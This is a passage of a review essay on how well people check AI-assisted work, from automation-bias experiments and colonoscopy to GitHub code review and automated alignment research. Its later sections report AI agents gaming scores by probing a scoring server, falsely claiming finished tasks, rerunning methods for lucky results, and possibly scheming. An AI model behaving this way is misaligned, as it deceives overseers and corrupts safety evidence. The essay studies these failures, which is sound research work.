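In the experiment by Jain and colleagues, showing workers the AI's evidence, reasoning and verdict raised their accuracy from 71% to 86% when the verdict was right. When it was wrong, they did significantly worse than the 61.5% that workers achieved without help. The gains and losses roughly canceled out, so this kind of help did not significantly improve overall accuracy.

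*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a similar result from a simulated diagnosis task, in which 223 health professionals were less accurate when the AI was wrong than when they worked without it.

Xu and colleagues also report overreliance, but their evidence is weaker. Participants who saw the AI's two most likely answers gained 17.4 points when the AI was right. When it was wrong, they gained 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant, so the AI helped them little, but there is no sign that it made them do worse.

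Someone who agrees with a wrong AI might have made the same mistake without it. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), eight pathologists reviewed the same cases with and without AI, four weeks apart. With AI, they gave 93 answers that matched its wrong answer. For 81 of those answers, the pathologist had also been wrong without AI, so at most 12 of the errors look like automation bias.

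People differ in how well they handle AI advice. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) had 2,784 participants check emissions figures that an AI system had extracted from company reports. Their attitudes toward AI predicted their success better than demographic factors did. According to *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a language model's suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced physicians but not those of specialists, and biased suggestions removed much of the benefit.

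### Evidence, explanations and delays

The help that worked best for Jain and colleagues' workers was a list of search results and quotations, without the AI's reasoning or verdict. It raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% on sentences the AI had judged correctly. On sentences the AI had misjudged, their accuracy was 64.0%, compared with 61.5% without help, so the evidence at least did no harm. The workers still had to decide for themselves, and the quotations could be useful even when the AI had drawn the wrong conclusion from them.

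Showing workers the AI's confidence along with its verdict did not have the same benefit. The confidence was fairly accurate on average, but workers who saw it relied too much on the AI. Showing them two AI arguments for opposite verdicts avoided this overreliance but didn't improve their accuracy, even when the AI's own verdict was right.

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites experiments in which explanations increased overreliance on AI, and others in which they reduced it because checking the AI's answer was easy compared with solving the task. A route drawn through a maze makes the answer easy to check, as a certificate does, but a fluent paragraph about why the route is correct does not.

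Other designs make people think before they see the advice. In 2021 Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested several, including one that asked people to decide first and one that made them wait for the AI's recommendation. As a group, these designs reduced overreliance more than explanations did, but people liked them less. Tufano and colleagues similarly recommend that developers see an AI review only after writing their own.

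The invented example shows why this order could help. A person who reads everything first catches 60% of the errors. If the AI then flags 60% of the remaining errors and the person accepts 80% of those flags, the total is

$$0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.6 \times 0.8 = 0.792,$$

or about 79%, compared with 60% when the person sees the AI's report first. The calculation is optimistic because it assumes that the AI does equally well on errors the person misses. This order also takes at least as long as an unaided review, so it does nothing for people who have too much to read.

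Splitting a task into smaller questions can reduce the work, but those questions may leave out what matters. Xu and colleagues had an AI model divide each question into parts and send the uncertain parts to people. This helped with long texts, but not with spotting deceptive AI behavior. For a conversation about gardening, for instance, the model sent people questions about the gardening advice, not about whether the AI in the conversation was acting suspiciously.

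In a later round of Jain and colleagues' experiment, the workers had more practice, and their unaided accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. The quotations no longer helped them, and showing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence now lowered their accuracy. An organization that tests its review tools only once, on new staff, could easily miss such a change.

### Colonoscopy with and without AI

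If people who rely on AI become less able to work without it, they may also become worse at noticing its mistakes. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen.

In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published *Augmentation or erosion?*, a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centers. It covered only colonoscopies performed without AI, in the three months before the centers introduced AI and the three months after. The share in which doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4% of 795 procedures to 22.4% of 648 (95% confidence interval for the fall, 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points).

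A fall of this size would matter to patients, but the researchers did not assign procedures to the two periods at random, so the patients or something else may have changed between the periods. After the centers introduced AI, the doctors used it for only some patients, so those they examined without it may not have been typical.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They counted the share in which the doctor found a polyp at least 5 millimeters across:

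| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group changed significantly between the first and last periods, but the confidence intervals include a fall of about five points in either group, nearly as large as the Polish one. The less experienced doctors had also gained more than a year of practice, which could have hidden some loss of skill.

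The two studies also measured different things, because the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients and the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once doctors stop using AI, but neither study followed the same doctors through a loss and a recovery.

Learning with AI might even help. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who had trained with AI got better results in later colonoscopies, but the comparison included only six doctors.

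A hospital might accept some loss of unaided skill if the AI is almost always available and helps doctors find more adenomas. In a Danish trial, *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy*, doctors found adenomas in 59.1% of patients with AI and 46.6% without. But a doctor with weaker unaided skills may be less likely to notice an adenoma that the AI misses.

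### Programmers who learn with AI

A person can also fail to acquire a skill in the first place. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, randomly divided 52 programmers into two groups and gave them up to 35 minutes for two tasks with Trio, a code library that none of them had used. Both groups could search the web, but only one had an AI assistant, which could write the complete solution. Both then took a quiz without AI.

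The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, a difference of about 0.74 standard deviations, and was not significantly faster. The gap was widest on debugging questions, which test the skill people need to check AI-written code. Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned more because it had to fix more errors, a median of three per person compared with one in the AI group.

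Quiz scores seemed to depend on how participants used the assistant. Those who asked only conceptual questions, or who asked for explanations along with code, averaged between 65% and 86%. Those who relied on the assistant to write or debug their code averaged between 24% and 39%. The lowest scores came from four people who repeatedly asked it to check or repair their work. These groups had only two to seven members, who chose their own approach, so the scores may reflect differences between the people as much as between the methods.

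In *How does AI impact skill formation?*, Goedecke accepts that people learn less from a task when they hand it to an AI, but disputes the result on speed. Many participants retyped the AI's code by hand, and excluding them, the AI group was about 25% faster. Goedecke also objects that the assistant used GPT-4o, already an old model, and argues that people who learn less per task may learn more overall if they complete more tasks. This last point is fair, and an experiment lasting about an hour can't settle it. The participants also had little reason to learn a library they might never use again.

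In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect with a different design. They had 54 students build a game for a web page, either with an agent that edited their code or with a chatbot that gave only short, general examples. The students who used the agent produced more accurate code in less time but understood it much less well, by more than 0.8 standard deviations. Most of them still preferred the agent.

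When the students had to extend their code without the agent, those who had used it earlier did slightly better. Balepur and colleagues report that this result reverses when they adjust for the quality of the original code. But the agent had improved that quality, so the adjustment may be misleading. The results on understanding are more convincing.

Two larger or longer studies found similar results, though neither establishes the cause. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who asked for AI help with logic puzzles did worse once the help was removed, but those who struggled may have been more likely to ask. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a site for programming contests, from 2018 to 2025. Signs of AI use during practice were associated with slower improvement among ordinary users, but not among those who qualified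 for elite contests.

### What short experiments can show about experts

Randomized experiments are good at isolating the effect of a display, such as quotations with or without a verdict, but less good at showing how strongly experts will rely on AI in their own jobs. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task. All four that found no bias tested experts on work like their own, and three other studies of that type found much weaker bias. Experiments on online workers may therefore exaggerate the bias.

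*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a randomized trial at real clinics in which physicians who received an AI report wrote notes much like those of physicians who did not. This suggests that the physicians who received the report didn't simply copy the AI's assessments. But the notes would also look alike if the physicians had ignored the AI, or if it usually agreed with them.

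Long use could also make experts more trusting than any short experiment would show. The AI in Jain and colleagues' study was wrong on about 40% of the sentences in the low-confidence set, so workers had many chances to notice its mistakes. An expert whose AI reviewer makes only one serious mistake a month may stop looking for mistakes, and most experiments could miss this because few last a month.

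*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) notes that records of everyday AI use can contain millions of observations but don't measure learning, while experiments that do measure it have at most about a thousand participants. Employers could help fill this gap by planting known errors in ordinary work, as airport security does by adding fake images of weapons to luggage scans. If they also withheld the AI's report on a random share of items, they could measure over several years how well their experts check with and without it.

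## How AI-written work is reviewed in practice

Experiments show how well people check AI's work when asked to, but not whether they check it in their ordinary work. Some of the best evidence of what they ordinarily do comes from GitHub, a website where programmers store code and propose changes to it. GitHub calls these proposals pull requests, and on public projects anyone can see the comments and approvals they received.

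### Whether anyone reviews AI-written code

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 pull requests that AI agents had written for popular projects. Most had no recorded review, and AI agents did most of the reviewing that took place. But people often don't review each other's code either. For some of the projects, the researchers could compare AI-written and human-written pull requests:

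| | AI-written, all projects | AI-written, shared projects | Human-written, shared projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recorded review | 61% | 29% | 35% |
| Only AI agents reviewed it | 23% | 41% | 35% |
| At least one person took part | 16% | 30% | 31% |

In the shared projects, people were about as likely to take part whether a person or an AI had written the code. The low overall figure comes from the other projects, where people took part in only about 10% of the AI-written pull requests.

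However, people take part in reviews in different ways. In the shared projects, 26% of people's comments on AI-written code were instructions to an AI agent, such as telling it to fix a failing test, compared with under 2% for human-written code. Duma and colleagues also counted "LGTM" (looks good to me) as human review but not a silent approval, even though a person can type "LGTM" without reading the code or read every line without commenting.

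*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict this picture of neglect. It covers 278,790 review conversations about specific blocks of code in 300 projects. Conversations started by a person had 11.8% more comments when the code was AI-written.

Both findings can be true because Duma and colleagues count pull requests, including those nobody discussed, while Zhong and colleagues count comments per conversation. If people ignore 84 of every 100 AI-written changes and have slightly longer conversations about the other 16, the average conversation length depends only on those 16.

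The difference in length is also small, about 2.0 comments compared with 1.8, and the count includes the AI agent's own replies. In one conversation, a reviewer asked an agent to move some changes into a separate pull request. The agent agreed, then said it couldn't create pull requests, and the exchange went on for 16 turns. Longer conversations may therefore reflect the trouble of directing an agent as much as careful checking. Questions about purpose or design made up 17% of reviewers' opening comments on AI-written code, compared with 31% on human-written code.

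When an AI agent started the review, about 86% of conversations ended without any reply. Projects adopted 16.6% of the code changes that AI reviewers suggested and 56.5% of those that people suggested. In 94% of the 928 conversations where an AI agent reviewed AI-written code, the agent was reviewing its own work, which makes correlated errors especially likely.

### More code and fewer comments per line

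*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) examines public code from 224 organizations that work on AI. It compares early 2024, when its methods detected no AI-written changes, with the three quarters up to June 2026. Each quarter had between 54,000 and 162,000 merged (accepted) pull requests.

Throughout the period, someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of the changes with no detected AI use. The rate was typically 8 percentage points lower for changes with detected AI use, but this gap disappears when each contributor counts equally. The review rate was much lower for 42 accounts that use automation to submit changes in bulk, falling from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. In projects that stayed active throughout, the rate for these accounts fell only to about 40%.

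The number of human comments per thousand lines fell much more. By June 2026 it was 36% of its early-2024 level for changes with detected AI use and 46% for the others. Reviewers may simply have been spreading the same effort over more code. The median regular contributor submitted 183% more code than in early 2024. If the number of comments had stayed the same, the rate would have fallen to about 35% of its early-2024 level.

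It is also unclear whether people now comment less on code that people wrote, because many changes with no detected AI use were probably written by AI. Bodkin and colleagues found traces of AI use in 17% of pull requests by the end of the period, but they call this a minimum. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least three-quarters of their new code.

Even the steady 80% review rate is weak evidence of careful review, because a person can approve a change on GitHub without writing anything. Excluding the bulk accounts, people commented on specific lines in only 20% to 26% of pull requests. Roughly half of all changes therefore had a formal human review but no comment on any line. Some of those reviewers may have read the code closely and found nothing wrong. But Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, has said he barely looks at raw code anymore.

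Research on patent offices provides better evidence of what happens when people have less time for each item, because it measures the quality of their decisions and not just the number of comments. Naito cites research on examiners who were given fewer hours per application when they were promoted. After promotion, they searched less for earlier inventions and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid. Programmers may respond differently to having less time.

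### What reviewers say they require

*Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries about how they review human-written and AI-written pull requests. About 65% said they initially trust AI-written ones less, and 61% said they require more evidence before approving them.

| Answer | For human-written code | For AI-written code |
|---|---|---|
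| Their own reasoning through critical cases is enough evidence to approve | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| They block approval if they are still uncertain | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| They pause the review if it is unclear who is responsible for the code | 14.6% | 29.3% |

Reviewers may not behave the way they say they do. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment in which 385 developers decided whether to accept code changes labeled "human" or "AI". The label had no clear effect on their decisions. They accepted more incorrect changes when the code was more complex, which is concerning if AI systems write code that is hard to follow. However, the experiment covered only single edits, and reviewers may be stricter with a whole pull request.

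The survey could also be accurate despite the GitHub records if reviewers are strict with the AI-written changes they examine but never open many of the others. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), the same respondents said that an AI-written change has to show it is worth their attention. They want it to be limited in scope and to come with a reason, evidence beyond automated tests, and a person who will answer questions and maintain the code.

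### Peer review with AI on both sides

Researchers now use AI both to write papers and to review them. Naito cites an estimate that 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026, a large machine-learning conference, were entirely AI-generated. The estimate doesn't distinguish reviewers who read the papers and used AI only to write up their opinions from those who passed on a model's assessment.

Invented references are more direct evidence of careless reading. About one in twenty papers accepted at NeurIPS and USENIX Security in 2025 had at least two references that probably don't exist. A reviewer who looked them up would have noticed. But few reviewers ever looked up every reference, and a paper with a false reference can still have a correct main result.

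### Correct proofs that nobody understands

Mathematicians disagree about how much it matters whether people understand a proof that a computer has checked. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026) contains a statement by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics. They accept that AI can solve major problems, but write that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. In the past, the solution to a famous problem usually contained new ideas, which mathematicians discussed and simplified until students could learn them from a textbook. The medalists fear that AI companies now announce solutions too quickly for this to happen.

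In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) apply the argument of their 1979 paper to the 722 manuscripts OpenAI released in October. They argue that human attention is limited and that posting a result doesn't ensure that mathematicians will examine and absorb it. They call the release "industrial pollution", which seems too harsh for a collection that solves many open problems, but they are right that somebody still has to read the manuscripts.

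Human review also becomes less reliable when people understand less of the mathematics, even if every proof is correct, because a person still has to judge whether the formal statement matches the intended claim. People learn to notice a faulty definition, or a theorem that covers only a special case, partly by working on problems themselves.

In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Gowers (2026) recalls trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem at about 11. The attempt failed, but Gowers found a pattern in the differences between powers. The squares 1, 4, 9 and 16 differ by 3, 5 and 7, and those differences increase by 2 each time. For nth powers, taking differences n times gives the constant n!, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. When a teacher covered the subject years later, Gowers understood it much better for having discovered this.

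If AI systems solve all the problems, fewer people may learn in this way. Goldberg (2026), in *Mathematics and AI*, worries that the tools, together with the way mathematicians judge each other, will leave no room for the young people who would have led the field in 20 years. If that happened, there would also be fewer people able to check formal statements. This is a plausible forecast, but no one has measured such an effect.

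Gowers agrees that mathematics faces a crisis but did not sign the medalists' statement. Mathematicians differ in whether they solve problems in order to understand or seek understanding in order to solve problems, and Gowers didn't want to tell the second group that their motives are wrong.

In the Proofs and Prompts post *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind rejects more of the statement. Nguyen points out that mathematicians routinely use theorems whose proofs they haven't fully digested, and that no individual can fully absorb the original proof of the classification of finite simple groups. Formally verified machine proofs would therefore add to what mathematicians can use. In the same post, M. Levent Doğan agrees with the medalists that understanding is the goal, but notes that universities and journals have long rewarded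 people for producing papers.

Nguyen is right that people can use a theorem without understanding its proof. But they have to understand what the theorem states, and it isn't clear how well they could do this if they rarely worked through proofs. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, mentions the possibility of leaving understanding to AI as well. People could ask an AI system to explain the statement, but then they would have to trust the explanation.

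In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede go further than the medalists and argue that a proof must give people understanding to count as a proof. This is mainly a dispute about the word "proof", and it gives no reason to doubt that the Riemann hypothesis is true.

Individual mathematicians can still choose to read what they rely on. In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)* (2026), the mathematician Idrissi describes giving a promising AI-written argument to two or three other models, asking them what is wrong with it, and then reading it critically. Idrissi finds that the models' objections often save time but doesn't treat their agreement as conclusive. This is a good use of AI reviewers, but it is limited to the number of arguments one person can read.

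### Limiting what enters review

One remedy is to accept only as much work as people can properly read. Naito proposes that an institution such as a patent office cap the time its reviewers spend, at 100 hours a week, for example. A program would estimate how much work each submission will take from things it can count, such as pages, patent claims and references. Let x_i be one of these counts divided by its median in past submissions, and w_i a weight. The score is

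$$S = \prod_i \max(1, x_i)^{w_i}.$$

With all weights equal to 1, a submission with twice the usual number of pages, claims and references scores 8. One with ten times the usual number of claims but very few pages and references scores 10, because counts below the usual number don't lower the score. Submissions with high scores, or from people who have used up their allowance, could still enter, but only after a verified person had waited for each one. Naito prefers waiting to fees because rich submitters could easily pay.

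The cap prevents reviewers from being overloaded, but it doesn't guarantee everyone a decision. If reviewers can just handle all the work submitted at the start, and submissions grow by 30% a year, then after five years they can take on only about 27% of submissions without building up a backlog. The limit would keep out good work along with bad. People also adapt to such rules. When the European Patent Office began charging for extra claims, applicants made fewer claims but kept their patents just as broad. Naito describes the system as a way to gain time. In Naito's simulation, which uses assumed figures, it delays overload by a median of three years compared with improving supervision alone.

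A software company could limit its AI agents more easily than an open-source project could, since it decides how many to run, but it would lose much of the speed it wanted from them. Open-source projects, which anyone can contribute to, often set conditions on contributions instead. Rahman and colleagues cite a survey of the 1,000 most popular GitHub projects, in which 118 had a policy on AI. About three-quarters of those policies require a person to be involved, although a project usually can't tell how closely that person read the code.

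### Checks that anyone can run again

You and colleagues, who want AI reviewers to run code and check evidence instead of predicting human scores, also model how closely papers' scores follow their true value. Suppose that reviewers properly check a share q of papers and judge the rest by appearances. Let r be the variance of the errors in those quick judgments, divided by the variance in the papers' true value. According to You and colleagues, the correlation between score and value is

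$$\rho = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + (1-q)^2\, r}}.$$

If r is 4, the correlation is 0.71 when reviewers check half the papers and 0.49 when they check a tenth. But this formula treats every score as a blend of a proper check and a quick judgment. If each paper gets one or the other, as the description suggests, the formula should use 1 − q instead of (1 − q)², where q is the share of papers checked. The correlation when half are checked then falls to 0.58. Under either formula, checking more papers raises the correlation, and AI systems can do some of that checking cheaply.

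With runnable evidence, people don't have to trust the AI system's opinion. If the system reports that a paper's code gives 0.62 and not the published 0.71, anyone with the code can run it to check. Written justifications are easier to fake. In a 2024 NeurIPS experiment cited by You and colleagues, an AI assistant helped authors comply with a checklist, but authors could get past the assistant with invented explanations.

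Many important questions have no runnable test. You et al. divide the effort a check takes by how decisive it is, on a scale from 0 to 1. Rerunning a simulation might take only an hour, but if its decisiveness is 0.05 because the simulation may not resemble the real world, the effective effort is 20 hours. An AI system could run only the easy tests and report that they all passed, so readers need a list of what it didn't test as well as the results.

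### Testing whether people understand

Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits, which test people's understanding directly. Independent auditors would choose a piece of work at an AI company, such as a new training method, and study it. Then, at short notice, they would call the people responsible to a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes. These people would have to explain the work without AI help, like students defending a thesis. For each important aspect, at least one of them would need to give good answers about the design, the code and the decisions behind them. They wouldn't have to explain why a trained model behaves as it does, since often nobody knows.

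If the team failed to explain the work, the company would have to pause the release of any system that depends on it until the team could. Repeated failures would suspend the whole unit's authority to release anything. This test would distinguish someone who read the code without commenting from someone who approved it without reading it, which a count of GitHub comments cannot do.

The auditors could examine only a sample. If a team doesn't understand a quarter of its work, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If it doesn't understand 5%, 17 audits have only a 58% chance, and reaching 99% takes 90. Random audits are therefore good at detecting a general loss of understanding but could easily miss one dangerous piece of work that nobody understands. The auditors could improve their chances by choosing work that seems to have received little human attention.

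The audits have other weaknesses. People might study just before the meeting, so the notice has to be short. The auditors need to be experts, and they may go easy on a company that pays them or controls their access. Most importantly, a team can understand its work well and still miss a bug in it. The proposal is also untested. Bodkin and colleagues suggest starting with a trial in which failures have no binding consequences, which would at least show how often the people responsible for AI-written work can explain it.

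## Checking safety research done by AI

If a reviewer misses a bug in ordinary code, the program usually fails at some point and somebody fixes it, but a mistake in the evidence that a new AI system is safe may go unnoticed until the system is in use. AI companies still want AI agents to do more safety research, because human safety researchers are few and new models arrive quickly. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that this could go badly wrong even if no agent tries to sabotage the work.

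### How research without sabotage could mislead

Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. In the plan that Bowkis and colleagues examine, people and one generation of AI agents together gather evidence about the next. They use it to produce an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the new agent is not scheming, or pursuing a hidden objective. If the probability is high enough, the company deploys the new agent, which then helps assess its successor.

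Bowkis and colleagues worry that this plan could fail by producing research that looks convincing but contains errors nobody notices, leading people to confidently deploy a misaligned agent. They set aside two other possible failures, that an agent sabotages the research or that nobody finds a way to align the next agent. In the second case, people would at least know that they had failed.

Such errors are likely in tasks that have no clear criterion for success and that people judge badly. People can judge some things well without a clear criterion. For example, they can recognize a bus in a photo without being able to define one. It is much harder to judge what an experiment implies about a model's behavior after release. Researchers cannot safely test a possibly dangerous model by giving it the chance to do serious harm, so they use substitutes, such as honesty tests and measurements of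 the model's internal activity, and have to judge how much these show.

Human scientists misjudge evidence too. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light traveled through a medium called the aether, and gave up the idea only after new experiments and Einstein's theory. In most sciences, later work can correct such mistakes, but a company that deploys a misaligned system may not be able to correct its mistake afterward.

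Bowkis and colleagues expect errors in AI research to be harder to spot than errors in human research. Training rewards agents for work that human judges approve, so the errors that remain tend to be those the judges miss. If an agent makes two kinds of error equally often, and reviewers catch 90% of the first kind but only 10% of the second, then 90% of the errors they miss are of the second kind.

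Agents may also make mistakes that no reviewer thinks to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model taking it. And agents can produce more research than people can read, or arguments that people can't follow.

Much of this is a forecast. Bowkis and colleagues cite company reports that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time on impossible coding tasks, and that GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing such tasks in 29% of samples. These figures show that the models will sometimes present bad work as good, but researchers caught them in these cases.

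### Ten papers that share an assumption

An assessment can be wrong even if every paper behind it is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each suggest the next agent isn't scheming but all rely on the same theory of how AI models behave.

To put invented numbers on this, suppose that a company starts with a 20% suspicion that the new agent is scheming. Each paper reports one test. An agent that isn't scheming always passes, and a scheming agent has an even chance. The new agent passes all ten. If the tests are independent, the probability that it is scheming is now

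$$\frac{0.2 \times (1/2)^{10}}{0.2 \times (1/2)^{10} + 0.8} \approx 0.00024,$$

or about 1 in 4,100.

Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, and that a scheming agent would then pass every test. The chance that a scheming agent passes all ten rises from about 0.001 to

$$0.1 + 0.9 \times (1/2)^{10} \approx 0.101.$$

The probability that the new agent is scheming is then about 2.5%, or 1 in 41, which is 100 times the earlier figure. Ten more successful tests based on the same theory would barely lower the probability, but one successful test that doesn't depend on the theory would halve it.

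The company should therefore look for different kinds of evidence. But someone first has to notice that the papers share a theory and estimate the chance that the theory is wrong, which none of the ten papers measures. It is easy to spot shared methods but harder to spot shared biases, which may come from the agents' training or the human reviewers. An agent could pick out a few key papers to make the evidence easier to combine, but people would then have to trust its choice. Bowkis and colleagues think AI debate doesn't yet solve this problem, because it breaks a claim into logical steps, whereas a safety assessment combines probabilities that depend on one another.

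### What people trust at each level of automation

*Automation collapse*, a 2024 post from the UK's AI Safety Institute, distinguishes four ways to use AI to develop a method for building safe systems.

| Who does the work | What people check | What they have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| People design the method and AI fills in details | The design | Their own argument that bad details can't make the method unsafe |
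| AI designs the method and people inspect test results | The results of tests that people specified | That the tests would expose any unsafe system the AI produced |
| AI designs the method and people also read its reasoning | The method, the experiments and the arguments | Their own ability to find flaws in unfamiliar work |
| AI does the work and people defer to it | Nothing | That the AI knows when it is right |

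According to the post, people still need to understand the AI's method even if they inspect only the results. The AI, its workspace and the tests form a procedure that people designed, and they need a reason to believe that it would catch an unsafe system. It therefore deserves as much scrutiny as any other human-designed safety method. The post also recommends asking whether a simpler procedure would work. For example, instead of letting an agent look for bad behavior in any way it can, developers could train a model only to rewrite situations until another model misbehaves.

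Passing a test is also weaker evidence if developers kept adjusting the model until it passed, an objection that nostalgebraist makes to Anthropic's account of testing Claude 4.

Checking an AI's reasoning as well as its results is harder than checking the results alone. For example, an AI doing safety research might try thousands of rewordings of a harmless request until one makes a model misbehave, then present the failure as if it had occurred naturally. To judge this evidence fairly, people would have to know how the AI found it.

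### Evaluating safety research like other science

Carlsmith is more hopeful in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), which classifies research by how people can evaluate it. Some research aims to improve a metric. "Normal science" relies on experiments and mathematics, which people have a good record of evaluating. In "conceptual research", such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, people can do little more than think and argue, and disagreements last much longer.

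Much safety research is normal science. For instance, researchers found that training a model to write insecure code made it misbehave in unrelated ways. Other researchers can repeat such experiments, often far faster than biologists can repeat theirs. Carlsmith proposes to automate this work first and use it to improve the evaluation of conceptual research. To test whether AI helps people judge work beyond their expertise, researchers could hide recent results in string theory from a model, then see whether physicists from other fields can reproduce them with its help. They could also train a model on easy physics problems and test it on medium ones, which they can still grade, to predict how it will do on hard ones they can't grade.

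Bowkis and colleagues doubt such predictions because nobody can confirm them on the task that matters. The model might start to behave differently at exactly the point where people can no longer grade its work. Still, the two sides partly agree. Bowkis and colleagues also recommend experiments on tasks that only experts can grade, and Carlsmith accepts that a safety assessment will remain partly conceptual, since somebody has to combine varied evidence into one estimate of risk.

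*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured one kind of judgment that this work requires. Experienced safety researchers scored AI-written research proposals, and the benchmark contains 92 pairs of proposals on which their preferences were fairly clear. Claude Fable 5 agreed with those preferences 60% of the time, which, with so few pairs, is barely distinguishable from guessing. Human researchers' agreement was estimated at only 77%, so even a model that matched them would often disagree with the benchmark.

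Resolution, a nonprofit whose founders include Bowkis's co-authors Geoffrey Irving and Jacob Pfau, plans to make AI-generated ideas pass both theoretical and experimental tests. Researchers would use theory to make predictions and experiments to check them. The founders expect their proofs to cover only simplified theories, so they would still need experiments even when they had a formal proof. They are not confident that automation will work in time.

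### AI agents that improve a safety score

Two Anthropic projects tried automated research on problems with measurable results. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), studied how a strong model can learn from a weaker one's imperfect labels, much as people may one day have to supervise AI systems smarter than themselves. The agents tried to maximize the share of the performance gap that the strong model recovers:

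$$\frac{\text{accuracy reached} - \text{weak teacher's accuracy}}{\text{accuracy with correct labels} - \text{weak teacher's accuracy}}.$$

Two researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents, which shared their findings and code, reached 0.97 in five days for about $18,000.

In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the agents didn't have the correct labels and had to send their predictions to a separate server for scoring, but they still cheated in ways none of the researchers had foreseen. They changed one prediction at a time to see whether the score rose, which revealed the correct label. On a coding task, they ran the programs they were supposed to judge. When the researchers patched the system, the agents found new ways to cheat. The researchers disqualified the cheating they detected.

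Wen and colleagues then tried two of the successful methods on new kinds of task. The best one scored 0.94 on math and 0.47 on code. The other scored 0.75 on math but made results on code worse. A trial on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system gave no significant improvement. The score of 0.97 is therefore impressive for the dataset the agents worked on, but they did not find a general solution.

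Chen, Wen and Kirchner used stricter checks in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026). They chose ten failures, including deception and agreeing with users' mistaken beliefs. For each failure, five Claude Opus 4.8 agents looked for ways to retrain a small model to do better on three to five public tests. A method scored zero unless it improved results on all of these tests. The agents never saw the test questions, and the researchers hid one further test from them entirely. Before training, each agent had to submit a description of its method, which Claude monitors compared with the code.

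For all ten failures, the top method beat the untrained model on the hidden test. Most of the gains also held in simulated conversations and on models up to 4.7 times as large. On the seven failures for which human researchers had proposed ideas, the agents' best method beat the best human idea. But the 28 human researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' best method was selected from about 150 attempts, so its result partly reflects luck.

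A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods as cheating, mostly because an agent had rerun the same method to get a higher score by chance. The monitor and the agents used the same model, so their errors may be correlated, and the monitor may have missed other cheating.

Another check was weaker than it looked. The researchers rejected any method that significantly reduced a model's general abilities. All ten winning methods lowered the score for following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points, but they passed because each drop was within the margin of error. If the methods had no real effect and the results were independent, all ten scores would drop only about once in a thousand times. The results aren't fully independent, because some of the methods started from the same model, but the pattern suggests a real decline that checking each method separately missed.

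In a further trial, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65% on an automated safety audit, compared with 72% for the released model. This is close to the situation that worries Bowkis and colleagues, in which one model helps align a stronger successor. But Sonnet 5 had been improving the score on the same audit, so the result may overstate how much safer the model became.

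People also chose the failures and the tests. Cotton-Barratt's *Three types of automated alignment work* (2026) classifies designing such measures as conceptual work, even though researchers usually do it alongside their experiments. frmsaul's *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (2026) proposes that AI systems, including untrusted ones, improve numbers that anyone can verify, while people decide which numbers matter.

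### Delegating before alignment is verified

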